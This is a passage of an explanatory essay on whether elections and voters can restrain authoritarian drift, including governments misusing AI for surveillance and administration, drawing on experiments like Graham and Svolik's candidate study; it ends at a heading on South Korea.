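# Can voters and candidate screening prevent authoritarian drift? Electoral accountability and government use of AI

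## How elections are supposed to restrain a government, and what AI adds

Electoral accountability is the control voters have over officials through their power to reward or remove them at elections. Democracies rely on it to keep policy roughly in line with what the public wants and to stop officials from abusing their power or making themselves impossible to remove. Artificial intelligence affects both because governments write the rules for AI companies and also use the technology themselves, in police work, benefit offices and war.

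Most of the power at issue belongs to the executive, meaning the president or prime minister and the ministries, agencies, police and armed forces they direct. Legislatures and courts exist partly to check the executive. When they weaken, restraining it depends more on voters.

### Authoritarian drift

Authoritarian drift is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, legislatures or civil liberties by an elected government. Political scientists usually call it democratic backsliding, though that phrase can also cover sudden breakdowns. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) distinguishes gradual backsliding from sudden breakdowns such as coups and executive coups. A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to oust the sitting executive. In an executive coup, the elected leader stays in office and suspends the constitution outright, as Alberto Fujimori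 did in Peru in 1992. Both are easy to recognize. Executive coups have also become rare in democracies. Bermeo counted five in the 1990s and one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

Executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, has become more common. The leader uses legal channels such as a parliamentary vote, a referendum or a decree, so each step can pass as the will of the people. Turkey is Bermeo's main example. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election resoundingly and increased its share of the vote in the next two. A 2010 referendum approved about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. In 2014 parliament gave the justice minister more control over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000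 sitting judges had lost their posts. Leaders often combine aggrandizement with what Bermeo calls strategic election manipulation, which means tilting the contest long before polling day, for example by packing election commissions or keeping rivals off the ballot.

A single step is weak evidence of authoritarian drift, because established democracies often change their election and media laws, and some of the institutions that Erdoğan weakened were not very democratic themselves. Citizens have to judge the pattern of steps, usually while the leaders taking them are still popular.

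The question now concerns established democracies as well as young ones. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, scores countries using the judgments of several thousand experts. In its *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 44 countries moving toward autocracy, up from 12 in 2005, and the new entries include Italy and the United Kingdom. The United States lost its rating as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in 2025 alone, to the lowest level in more than a century. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) describes that year using Bermeo's term "executive aggrandizement". These are expert judgments and people dispute them, but the electoral parts of the American score have stayed stable so far. If that is right, the checks between elections have weakened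 while elections themselves still work.

### Sanctioning and selection

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), James Fearon defined one person as accountable to another if the first is understood to have a duty to act on the second's behalf, and the second can reward or punish the first for how they do it. An employee is accountable to an employer in this sense, and an elected politician is accountable to the electorate. But the electorate consists of millions of people, most of whom have never met and who disagree about what the politician should do.

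Voters can use their power in two ways. Sanctioning means voting against an incumbent because of what the incumbent did. For example, people who like a mayor's record on schools might still vote for the challenger because the mayor had the police follow a rival's car with license plate cameras. Selection means choosing the candidate they expect to behave well in office. In an open race for mayor, voters might pass over a former prosecutor who once leaked files on personal critics, because they expect similar abuses if that candidate wins.

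Fearon saw that punishing misconduct and choosing the better candidate can conflict. Suppose voters swore to throw out any mayor who spied on opponents, and the incumbent spied anyway. They expect the incumbent to do a job worth 6 out of 10 over the next term, and the challenger a job worth 5. No vote can undo the spying, and carrying out the threat means accepting a 5 instead of a 6, so a voter who only wants the better mayor next term re-elects the incumbent. The mayor could work this out in advance, and so had little reason to fear the threat. Voters can easily make such a threat credible only when the candidates are otherwise interchangeable and switching has no downside.

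The conflict is only partial, because spying on a rival is also evidence about the mayor. If the news lowers what voters expect of the next term from 6 to 4, they will prefer the challenger for purely forward-looking reasons, and punishing the mayor will require no sacrifice. The threat of punishment is therefore credible for abuses that change people's minds about a politician, but weak for abuses that voters already expected, excuse, or consider minor next to everything else the politician offers. Some voters will punish on principle even if it leaves them worse off, and experiments can estimate how many.

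### Why there are usually two parties to choose from

How much a voter must give up to punish a government depends on who else is on the ballot. Under plurality voting, each district elects one person, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that this rule favors two large parties. His *Factors in a Two-Party and Multiparty System* (1972) gives the example of a district with 100,000 moderates and 80,000 communists. A single moderate candidate would win, but if two moderates split the vote evenly, each gets 50,000 and the communist takes the seat.

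Two effects follow. The mechanical effect is that small parties win a much smaller share of seats than of votes. In 1964 the British Liberals took 11.2 percent of the vote and 1.4 percent of the seats. The psychological effect is that voters expect this and abandon the weaker of two similar parties so that the larger one can beat their common opponent. Duverger did not think the result was automatic. He saw the electoral system as one of several forces, and thought it tended to hold back new parties and speed the decline of weak ones.

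Later studies support that caution. Singer's *Was Duverger Correct?* (2012) examined 6,745 single-seat contests in 53 democracies and found that under plurality rule the top two parties generally took more than 90 percent of a district's vote, although third parties did not vanish. Blais argues in *Duverger's Law is Wrong But* that the pattern fits the United States but not Britain or Canada. In Singer's data, the third-placed party's vote exceeded the gap between the top two in only 1.4 percent of American districts, compared with 30 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the United Kingdom.

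An American voter can punish an incumbent most effectively by voting for the other large party. Switching from the incumbent to that party changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Staying home or backing a third party instead changes it by one. But a voter who dislikes the other large party's positions on taxes, abortion, immigration and other issues has to help elect a party that holds them.

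An offsetting advantage is that when voters do switch, they can punish a government severely. Duverger cites an old British rule of thumb, the cube law, under which the ratio of two parties' seats equals the cube of the ratio of their votes. A party that slips from 52 to 48 percent of the vote would fall from about 56 to 44 percent of the seats. Real elections follow the formula only loosely, but a small number of defectors can still remove a government from office.

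### What an executive can do with AI

An executive can deploy, buy and regulate AI, and put pressure on the firms that make it, as part of ordinary government. Executive misuse of AI means using AI, or government power over AI companies, to break the law, escape oversight or entrench those in office. The definition includes more than lawbreaking because a government can entrench itself through valid statutes, as Turkey's government has.

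Deployment is the most visible part. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six systems from conception to use:

- Flock Safety's license plate readers in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom
- SlimmeCheck, a Dutch tool for checking welfare applications
- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to pick out suspected militants as targets
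- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a Chinese police system that gathers data on residents and flags some of them as suspicious
- Sfera, a Russian facial recognition system

The researchers found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in varying mixtures, although they had expected sharp differences between kinds of regime. These features were police access to data that other agencies had collected for administration, gaps in regulation, and human reviewers who didn't check the system as they were supposed to. The six cases were chosen partly because they looked worrying, so they can't show how common such features are, but they do show that elections alone do not keep them out.

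Surveillance is also where AI makes the clearest difference. One of the Turkish laws that Bermeo describes let the national intelligence agency collect data from any entity in the country without a judge's permission. The number of staff available to read the data used to limit such a power. Sania and colleagues point to a dramatic fall in the cost and labor that surveillance requires, so a government can now use an old legal power much more widely without amending the law.

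The use of AI in administration attracts less attention. A 2024 Ernst & Young survey found that 64 percent of US federal employees used an AI application daily or several times a week (cited in George and Klaus, 2026, *AI and Democracy*). The Department of Veterans Affairs alone runs 367 AI systems across healthcare, benefits and services (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). Most of this is presumably harmless and some of it must be useful, but supervision is a worry. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). AI can also do the work of officials who might have refused an improper order.

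When a government agency uses a model to score people's files, someone has to decide which score triggers an audit, who gets an exception, and what reasons the agency must give. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that writing these rules down makes administration easier to inspect, but that the next executive inherits them too. A hostile successor can see from the written rules which thresholds to move, and the change may look like routine maintenance.

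The executive buys AI, so it decides which companies grow on public money and on what terms. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in federal AI contracts. The executive also regulates AI developers and can shape what they must test or disclose, and who they may sell to.

Government pressure on a company is harder to see because it needs no new rule. An agency can delay a permit, open an investigation, or hint that the company's next contract depends on cooperation. In Turkey, many news outlets belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts, and more than eighty journalists lost their jobs during the 2013 Gezi Park protests. An AI developer with large public contracts is vulnerable in a similar way, and the government might press it for access to users' data or a model with fewer restrictions.

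### Steering AI policy and stopping abuse

People often confuse the question of whether voters can steer AI policy with the question of whether they can stop a government from abusing AI. These are separate questions because an electorate might manage one and fail at the other.

To steer AI policy through elections, voters need views on issues such as safety testing or data center subsidies, parties must offer different answers, and the winner must follow through. Stopping a government from abusing AI requires less agreement about the technology. A country evenly divided on how to regulate chatbots could still unite against a tax agency that used a model to pick the president's critics for audits. Steering policy successfully also may not prevent abuse. Voters could elect a party that promises strict rules for AI companies, get those rules, and still find the same government using facial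 recognition on protesters.

Abuse can also be harder to correct than a poor AI policy. If voters choose a poor policy, they can usually choose again in a few years, though some mistakes will be hard to undo by then. But a government that uses AI to harass opponents or purge voter rolls makes itself harder to vote out.

### What it takes for voters to prevent abuse

For public opposition to stop an abuse, or to deter one, four things have to happen.

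1. *People outside the executive notice the abuse.* Bermeo observes that changes to electoral rules can seem too arcane to rouse a crowd. A model that ranks files inside an agency is more obscure still. When a 2025 survey asked Californians whether AI had improved their access to government services, 37 percent said they didn't know, as George and Klaus report. People who can't tell what AI is doing to their own dealings with the state are badly placed to spot its misuse.

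2. *Enough of them object.* Aggrandizement tends to occur where a majority for it is already forming. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, drew on sixteen cases and named polarization as one of three mechanisms behind the process. In the terms of the mayor example, polarization lowers the score that voters give the challenger, so a worse abuse is needed before they will switch.

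3. *They act together.* Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, modeled citizens who can unseat a ruler only if enough of them rebel, while each has only a private impression of how the government is doing. Anyone who moves first may end up alone. An election eases the problem by giving everybody the same date and a cheap, secret way to act. Between elections the problem returns, and small steps make it worse, because judges protest at one measure and journalists at another.

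4. *Institutions respond in time.* Officials must count the votes honestly, courts must rule, and a legislature must use its powers before the executive controls them. Haggard and Kaufman list control of the legislature among their three mechanisms. Turkey's judges lost their posts in six months, and most national elections are four or five years apart.

If each of the four links had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 41 percent of the time. In practice the links are not independent, since a flagrant scandal strengthens all of them and a captured court weakens more than one. Some links can also be bypassed, as when a single plaintiff gets a judge to halt a program without any public outcry. Still, strengthening one link usually does little to make up for the failure of another.

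At the end of 2015 Bermeo could point to two hopeful cases. In Ecuador, after protests and losses in local elections, President Rafael Correa announced that he would not run again in 2017. In Venezuela, the opposition had just won a supermajority in the national legislature over the party Hugo Chávez founded. Ten years later, Nord and colleagues place Venezuela among the least democratic countries in the world. Its voters had noticed, objected and acted together, but the government still held the presidency and the supreme court, which stripped the new legislature of its powers.

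## How many voters punish undemocratic conduct

Whether voters re-elect a mayor who spies on rivals depends partly on how much better they think the mayor is than the challenger in other respects. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, measured this kind of trade-off by having Americans choose between candidates and inferring from those choices how much the voters valued democracy. Asking people directly whether they support democracy would have revealed little, because more than 85 percent of Americans agree that it is better than any other form of government.

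### A model of the trade-off

In Graham and Svolik's model, a voter marks a candidate down for holding policies far from the voter's own, and marks the candidate down again for taking an undemocratic position. With a single policy issue, the candidate's score is:

score = −α(x − p)² − δM

Here x is the policy the voter wants and p is the policy the candidate offers. M is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise. The weight α is how much the voter cares about the policy, and δ is how much they care about democracy. The voter picks whichever candidate scores higher.

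Suppose policy runs from 0 on the far left to 10 on the far right, with the Democrat at 4 and the Republican at 6, and let α be 1 and δ be 4. If both candidates respect democratic rules, everyone to the right of 5 votes Republican. If the Republican then promises to ignore court rulings, the dividing line moves to 6. Voters between 5 and 6 still prefer the Republican's policies, but not by enough to outweigh that promise, so they switch to the Democrat, while everyone to the right of 6 still votes Republican.

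If the candidates are at 3 and 7 instead and the voters stay the same, the same promise moves the line only to 5.5. In general, the line moves by δ/(2αd), where d is the distance between the candidates. The penalty therefore shrinks when the candidates move apart or voters care more about policy, even if nobody has become less attached to democracy. It also shrinks when few voters are near the middle, because those are the voters who switch.

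### The candidate experiment

In August and September 2018, Graham and Svolik asked a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans to choose 16 times between two candidates for a state legislature. They randomly varied the candidates' age, gender, race, profession, experience and party. Each candidate also had an economic platform, on income tax or school funding, and a social one, on immigration or marijuana.

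The last attribute was something the candidate had said or done. In seven of the 16 choices, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position and the other a neutral one. The undemocratic positions included:

- backing a redistricting plan that would give the candidate's party 2 or 10 extra seats even though it had lost ground in the polls
- proposing fewer polling stations in areas that favor the other party
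- saying that a governor from the candidate's party should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators won't cooperate
- saying that the governor should ignore unfavorable rulings by judges the other party appointed
- saying that the governor should prosecute journalists who allege misconduct without revealing their sources

The opponent's entry was deliberately dull, such as service on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. The same respondents had rated the undemocratic practices one to three weeks earlier, and the vast majority recognized them as such.

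Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's average vote share from 50 percent to 38.3 percent, a loss of 11.7 points and a heavy defeat in an otherwise even race. The loss was largest for calling for the prosecution of journalists, at 16.1 points, followed by 14.1 for ignoring courts. It was only 10.5 for rule by executive order, although that is the position closest to executive aggrandizement. Respondents were harder on candidates who had had extramarital affairs or been convicted of underpaying taxes.

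Respondents were more forgiving when punishing a candidate meant voting for the other party. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, 63.1 percent backed their own party's candidate when neither candidate had taken an undemocratic position. That fell to 54.8 percent when their own candidate had taken one, a loss of about one supporter in eight. Graham and Svolik estimate that voters punish violations by their own party about half as severely as violations by the other party, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans.

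Many of the contests were also unrealistic. Random assignment produces Republicans with very liberal platforms and pairs of rivals who agree on everything. Graham and Svolik removed the least plausible contests in stages:

| Contests included | Loss of vote share, in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| Only a Democrat against a Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
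| As above, and the platforms differ | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| As above, and the Republican is to the right on both economic and social policy | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

The 3.5 percent in the last row is the study's best-known result, but it is very uncertain. Its interval includes both no penalty and one nearly as large as the average across all contests. Graham and Svolik's March 2019 draft put the figure at 5.5 percent. The decline from the first row to the last is more certain, because the intervals in those rows do not overlap.

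### Polarization and the size of the penalty

The drop from 11.7 to 3.5 is what the model predicts when party and policy line up, as they do in real American elections. Graham and Svolik also checked the prediction in other ways. In a simulated electorate made up entirely of people who saw little policy difference between the candidates, the undemocratic candidate lost 12.9 points. In an electorate of people who strongly favored one side's policies, the loss was 3.0 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the candidates offered the same policies, or their differences cancelled out, 15.9 percent of respondents defected, and the rate fell substantially as the platforms moved apart.

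Most strong partisans preferred an undemocratic candidate from their own party to a democratic one from the other. Among people with any party leaning, only independents who leaned toward a party abandoned its undemocratic candidates in large enough numbers to defeat them.

In a primary, a Republican can reject an undemocratic Republican without helping a Democrat. The penalty was somewhat larger in contests within a party (13.3 points) than in contests between parties (10.4 points). But Democrats punished undemocratic Republicans more severely than other voters did, and most states don't let Democrats vote in a Republican primary.

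Like Graham and Svolik, other researchers have found that party outweighs democracy. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published its own candidate experiment in 2018. Graham and Svolik report that Carey and colleagues used it to show that voters punish undemocratic conduct, but that partisanship in particular can overwhelm the effect. In *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, Scoggins (2022) pooled experiments of this type and found that respondents reliably punished undemocratic behavior on average, but warns that the average obscures an important subset of contests. The table above shows how much that can matter.

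### An assault on the eve of an election

Survey respondents have nothing at stake when they choose between imaginary candidates, so Graham and Svolik also looked for a real election in which only some voters knew about a candidate's misconduct. They found one in Montana, which held a special election for its only US House seat in May 2017. The evening before the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a *Guardian* reporter who had been pressing him about health care. By morning, the state's three major newspapers had withdrawn their endorsements of Gianforte. But most Montanans vote by absentee ballot, and election offices had received 92.5 percent of those ballots before the attack.

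Because absentee and election-day voters differ, Graham and Svolik compared how far each group had shifted since the November 2016 House race, rather than comparing their votes directly. The shift among absentee voters serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the assault, and any extra drop among election-day voters is the punishment. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have shifted by the same amount. The data came from 87 precincts in five counties that had counted the two kinds of ballots separately.

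The assault lowered Gianforte's share of the two-party vote by 3.6 points among election-day voters. The loss was smaller in more Republican precincts. Graham and Svolik's estimates imply a drop of about 8 points where the parties had tied in 2016, about 5 points where the Republican had taken 60 percent, and none where the Republican had taken around 76 percent.

Gianforte won by 50.2 percent to 44.1. Absentee ballots made up 73 percent of the total, so most voters had no chance to react. If they had all reacted as election-day voters did, and if the five counties were typical of the state, Gianforte's estimated lead would have been about one point, too small to tell who would have won given the uncertainty in the estimate.

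Hitting a reporter is a crime, and voters could object to it without thinking about press freedom. They also had less than a day to consider it. The Montana result is therefore better evidence that partisanship makes voters punish misconduct in general less than of how much they value democracy.

### How large a lead protects a candidate

In a hypothetical district with 100,000 voters, a candidate is on course to win by 54,000 to 46,000, a lead of 8 points. The candidate then takes an undemocratic position, and 3.5 percent of all voters, or 3,500 people, switch to the opponent. The candidate still wins, by 50,500 to 49,500. If the lead had been 6 points, or 53,000 to 47,000, the same 3,500 switches would have made the candidate lose by 50,500 to 49,500. The break-even lead is 7 points, twice the share that switches, because each switch changes the margin by two votes.

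If those 3,500 people stay home instead, the break-even lead is only 3.5 points. The candidate who began 6 points ahead wins 49,500 to 47,000.

Few House seats are that close. Using the unrounded threshold of 6.9 points, Graham and Svolik found that 5.1 percent of districts (about 22 of 435) had a smaller margin in 2016 and 15.2 percent (about 66) did in 2018. In all the others, a candidate from the majority party could openly take one of these positions and still expect to win. The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate it is based on, though. It would be 11 points using the earlier draft's 5.5 percent, and 19 points at the top of the published interval. A penalty that leaves most members safe could still change which party controls the House, because a party can lose its majority by losing only a few seats.

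The evidence on whether disaffected voters switch or abstain is mixed. States United's *Election Denier Penalty Data Dashboard* (2023) covers the 2022 midterms, when many Republican candidates denied that Joe Biden had won the 2020 presidential election. States United found that having such a candidate on the ballot did not affect turnout, and concluded that the penalty came largely from people voting for the opponent. But in the three American survey experiments in Aarslew's *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments* (2026), most of the partisans who abandoned their own candidate chose an independent over the opponent when they had that option.

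### Do voters see the violation?

In Graham and Svolik's model, voters know that their candidate has broken democratic rules and accept this to get the policies they want. Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argues that many people never face that choice because they persuade themselves that their side has done nothing undemocratic.

In late 2020 Krishnarajan had about 3,300 Americans read short accounts of an unnamed senator. Some described ordinary politics, such as a press conference calling for the abolition of Obamacare. Others added a violation of democratic norms, such as barring every liberal newspaper journalist from the press conference, or proposing a ten-year ban on union leaders running for Congress alongside tax cuts. Each account had a matching version in which the senator was on the left and any people excluded were conservative journalists or business leaders.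 Respondents then said whether the senator's behavior made the country more or less democratic.

Among left-wing respondents, 62 percent considered the violations highly undemocratic when the senator was right-wing, compared with 36 percent when the senator was left-wing. Among right-wing respondents, 51 percent did so when the senator was left-wing, compared with 27 percent when the senator was right-wing. Almost half of each camp thought ordinary behavior by the other side made the country much less democratic. The partisan gap was wider for proposals to restrict protest, campaigning or the right to run for office than for milder acts such as a misleading advertisement, so the two camps don't necessarily agree more when a violation is more blatant.

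Krishnarajan estimates that 66 percent of respondents saw undemocratic conduct by their own side as no less democratic than normal conduct by the other side. The true share of individuals is probably lower, because the estimate counts everyone in the parts of the political spectrum where this was the typical response. The broader pattern appeared in most of the 22 democracies where Krishnarajan repeated the experiment, though people in old, well-functioning democracies rationalized less. Israel showed no consistent pattern.

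This seems to clash with Graham and Svolik's finding that respondents recognized undemocratic practices. But their respondents rated practices in a list, while Krishnarajan's judged a politician who was fighting for or against something they cared about. Petrova (2026), in *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*, reports a newer study in which Americans' views of norm-breaking often depended on which party would benefit.

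Rationalization doesn't fully explain this loyalty, because most respondents who recognized and disliked their party's cheating still wouldn't vote for the other party. In his largest experiment, Aarslew told some respondents that their own party had won a congressional election through misinformation or mail-in ballot fraud. Their support for the party was 28 points lower on a 100-point scale than that of people who read about a fair win, but the share who would vote for the other party next time was only 6.4 points higher. When the offense was gerrymandering (drawing district lines to favor one party), support fell by 4.4 points and defection rose by about 2 points. Aarslew measured these reactions right after people read the story, so the disappointment may not have lasted.

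The two explanations call for different remedies. Voters who knowingly put up with a violation might switch if the other party offered more attractive policies, but voters who see no violation have to be convinced that one occurred, and the source of the report may matter. In another of Aarslew's experiments, a report of gerrymandering by the reader's own party raised defection by 3 points when it came from a friendly network (Fox News for Republicans, MSNBC for Democrats) but had no effect on votes when it came from the opposing network. Most of the other differences between the two sources were too small to be sure of.

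Some voters may also disagree about what democracy requires. Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen (2025), in *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, explored this possibility with a candidate experiment in Poland. A voter who thinks democracy means the majority gets its way might see a governor who overrules the courts as democratic, even without any bias toward a party.

### Candidates who denied the 2020 result

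*Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms* (Malzahn and Hall, 2024) studies real candidates for governor, senator, attorney general and secretary of state, the official who runs elections in most states. Its preferred estimate compares Republicans on the same state's ballot, so that election deniers don't appear stronger just because they ran in conservative states. Those who denied the 2020 result did 3.2 points worse than those who did not. Other ways of classifying the candidates and adjusting for each state's politics gave gaps of 2.0 to 4.5 points.

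That shortfall was enough to matter in close races. In 20 of the statewide contests, the winner took less than 53 percent of the two-party vote. Split Ticket's *The Electoral Impact of Election Denial* (2023) reports a larger average shortfall of 7 points in five battleground races for secretary of state. Voters in those races probably heard more about the issue than most, and they were choosing the person who would oversee the next election, so the figure shouldn't be applied to other offices.

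Malzahn and Hall estimated a penalty of zero in House races, and their data make a loss of more than 0.6 points unlikely. They suggest as possible reasons that House districts are often more partisan than states and that House members have less power over how elections are run. Bartels and Carnes (2023) found that election deniers won higher vote shares among House incumbents. In Republican primaries, deniers had an estimated advantage of about 2 points, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could easily be zero or a small disadvantage.

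These figures compare election deniers with other Republicans. The deniers may also have been less experienced or more extreme, in which case voters were partly punishing them for that. On the other hand, the 3.2 points don't include any damage election denial did to the whole party, such as voters turning against every Republican because of Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 result.

A Danish research review, *Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians?* (2026), describes undemocratic leaders in Western democracies as able to break one rule after another without voters punishing them. The 2022 US election results suggest that this claim is too strong for competitive statewide races but about right for House races.

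### Whether survey experiments get the size right

The 3.2-point gap in 2022 is close to the 3.5 percent that Graham and Svolik estimated for realistic contests. This is mildly reassuring, but the match may be luck, because the two numbers measure different things and the 3.5 percent estimate is very imprecise.

Experiments could understate how much voters punish undemocratic conduct. Graham and Svolik chose incremental violations of the kind American politicians have attempted, and an open move toward dictatorship might lose a candidate far more votes. Their respondents also judged one race at a time. A real American ballot lists many offices, so a Republican voter can reject one Republican candidate and still vote for the party everywhere else, which makes it easier to punish that candidate. A leader who breaks rules for years might also lose supporters gradually, which a single survey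 can't detect.

There are better reasons to think survey experiments overstate how many voters punish undemocratic conduct. Incerti's *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020) combined experiments on what happens when voters learn that a politician is corrupt. Corrupt candidates lost about 32 points in survey experiments but about zero in field experiments, where researchers gave people information before a real election. Some of that gap may come from people not reading the leaflets they were given. But survey respondents also know they are supposed to disapprove of corruption, and a hypothetical vote can't put a party they dislike in office. The better candidate experiments reduce this problem by making respondents give up something else they want, which is one reason to prefer Graham and Svolik's estimate of 3.5 percent to their 11.7 percent.

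Real politicians can also defend their conduct to voters. Gerrymandering lost a party some support in Aarslew's experiments, where nobody argued for it. But in a YouGov poll that Aarslew cites, 66 percent of Republican voters approved of Republican plans to redraw districts ahead of the 2026 midterms, and 11 percent disapproved. Californians then voted to change their own congressional map in response to the redistricting in Texas. Each side could present its plan as a necessary answer to the other's.

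Finally, researchers in these experiments tell respondents about the violation in plain words just before they choose. Voters in 2022 could also hear candidates deny the 2020 result in public. But if a tax agency's model singled out the president's critics for audits, it might take a leak or a lawsuit to reveal it, and only voters who heard the story and believed it could punish the conduct.

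## Why public resistance often comes late, and when it works

Between elections, people who notice and hate an abuse may still do nothing, because resisting alone is risky and usually fails. They need reason to believe that enough others will resist at the same time.

### Resistance as a coordination problem

Barry Weingast gave the standard account in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). A ruler faces two groups of citizens, A and B, and falls if both resist. But the ruler can take from one group and share some of the proceeds with the other. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, put numbers on the model so that they could run it in a laboratory:

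| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler respects both groups | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruler takes from A, nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Ruler takes from A, only A resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Ruler takes from A, only B resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Ruler takes from A, both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

B does better by staying passive whatever A does. A expects this and doesn't protest, because a protest without B would fail and leave A worse off. The ruler ends up with 8 instead of 6, but the three together end up with 19 instead of 22.

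Weingast's solution is that the game repeats. B may resist on A's behalf today so that A will help when the ruler targets B. Suppose that if B stands by now, A will never help B again, and the ruler will take from both groups in every later round. B then gets 9 now, and each group gets 2 in every later round. If B resists, the ruler backs off, and B gets 7 now and 8 in every later round. Resisting is better for B as long as B values each round more than a quarter as much as the one before.

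This bargain holds only if A and B agree on what counts as a wrong. A law that closes a hostile broadcaster may look like censorship to its viewers and like ordinary licensing to everyone else. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that lasting constitutions help by creating focal points, public limits that citizens can recognize and expect others to recognize too.

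The model assumes that both groups see the abuse, that each cares only about its own payoff, and that joint resistance always works. The model is hard to refute with historical evidence because permanent abuse is also a stable outcome of the repeated game. The claim that people hold back for lack of coordination is easier to test. It would be wrong if people who could signal their intentions to each other resisted no more than people who couldn't.

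Cason and Mui ran the test with 522 students. When they reshuffled the groups every round and allowed no communication, rulers took from at least one of the two citizens 92.5 percent of the time. Letting the citizens exchange nonbinding messages about whether they intended to resist cut this rate to 75.3 percent. When the same three people also stayed together for 50 rounds, the rate fell to 44.3 percent. Keeping groups together without messages helped less than Weingast's argument suggests, with rates between 67 and 88 percent.

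Resistance often comes late partly because rulers remember who resisted. Among the eight-round games where abuse became routine, there were nine in which only the favored citizen resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the ruler made that citizen the next victim. Favored citizens resisted 30.2 percent of the time when the experimenters hid citizens' identities from the ruler, compared with 12.8 percent when they didn't. The participants were students playing for small sums, so these rates are a poor guide to how many people would resist a police force. Still, the result suggests that cheap surveillance, besides hiding or enabling abuses, helps a government identify which of its own supporters have resisted.

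Joint resistance depended most on whether the favored citizen had signaled an intention to resist. It succeeded at most 4 percent of the time when that citizen had not, and 48 to 70 percent of the time when both citizens had. In a later experiment, *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), Cason and Mui found that free-form messages raised the rate of successful joint resistance from 15 to 58 percent.

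### Why gradual steps get through

A government that moves in small legal steps never clearly crosses a line. Haggard and Kaufman found in their sixteen cases that incremental abuses divided and disoriented the opposition. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), people trying to defend democracy are prepared for violent takeovers but often disagree about whether a seemingly legal measure is a threat. Two formal models explain why resistance comes late, but they make different assumptions about what voters know.

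In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) consider an incumbent who can repeatedly take steps to tilt the system, and they assume that voters see every step. Each one raises the incumbent's chance of staying in office after voters have turned against the government. Suppose three steps raise that chance to 20, then 40, then 60 percent. Voters who withdraw their support after the first step still have an 80 percent chance of removing the incumbent, but those who wait for the third have only a 40 percent chance.

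Voters may wait anyway. In this model they don't value democracy for its own sake, only for the better governments it lets them choose later. If the incumbent is much more appealing than any likely challenger, that option is worth little to them, and they knowingly accept backsliding. An unpopular incumbent also backslides, because voters will oppose such a leader whatever happens and tilting the system is the only way to stay in office. Luo and Przeworski conclude that democracy is safe only when challengers are neither very attractive nor very unattractive. Evidence that backsliding is just as common in countries with middling challengers, or that a popular incumbent's supporters had not understood what the incumbent's steps were for, would count against their account.

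*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2025), by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, assumes that voters oppose authoritarianism but can't tell what the government intends. As Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, the incumbent is either an ideologue, who wants a court reform to pass bold policies, or a closet autocrat, who also wants the power itself. Both may propose the largest reform that voters will tolerate, in which case voters can't tell from the reform which type they have.

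Suppose one incumbent in five is secretly an autocrat and the rest are ideologues. Re-electing the incumbent after the reform leaves voters better off by 2 under an ideologue and worse off by 6 under an autocrat. On average they gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4, so they re-elect the government, and one time in five they regret it. They would refuse to re-elect it if they put the chance of an autocrat above one in four, so a leaked memo could be enough to change their minds.

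The model predicts that telling voters more about a government's intentions will change their support. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg report that a survey experiment in Poland clearly supported the model's implications. But another Polish experiment, *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, found that supporters of whichever party proposed to change checks and balances thought its intentions benign, while supporters of other parties thought them malicious. When a motive is unclear, voters evidently don't assume that good and bad intentions are equally likely. Participants were also less suspicious of an administrative reform than of a change to checks and balances, and most government AI will look like an administrative reform.

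The two models imply different remedies. Better evidence can change the votes of people who are unsure what a government intends, but it will do little to sway those who understand and consent until a more appealing challenger comes along. Both models could be true of different voters in the same country.

More frequent warnings of power grabs can make them harder to deter. In a model by Miller that Grillo and colleagues review, voters can't observe a power grab, so they rely on warnings from an opposition that would gain office if they rose up. The readier voters are to mobilize, the more the opposition is tempted to raise false alarms. An incumbent who expects an uprising either way then has less reason to refrain from a power grab.

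### South Korea, December 2024

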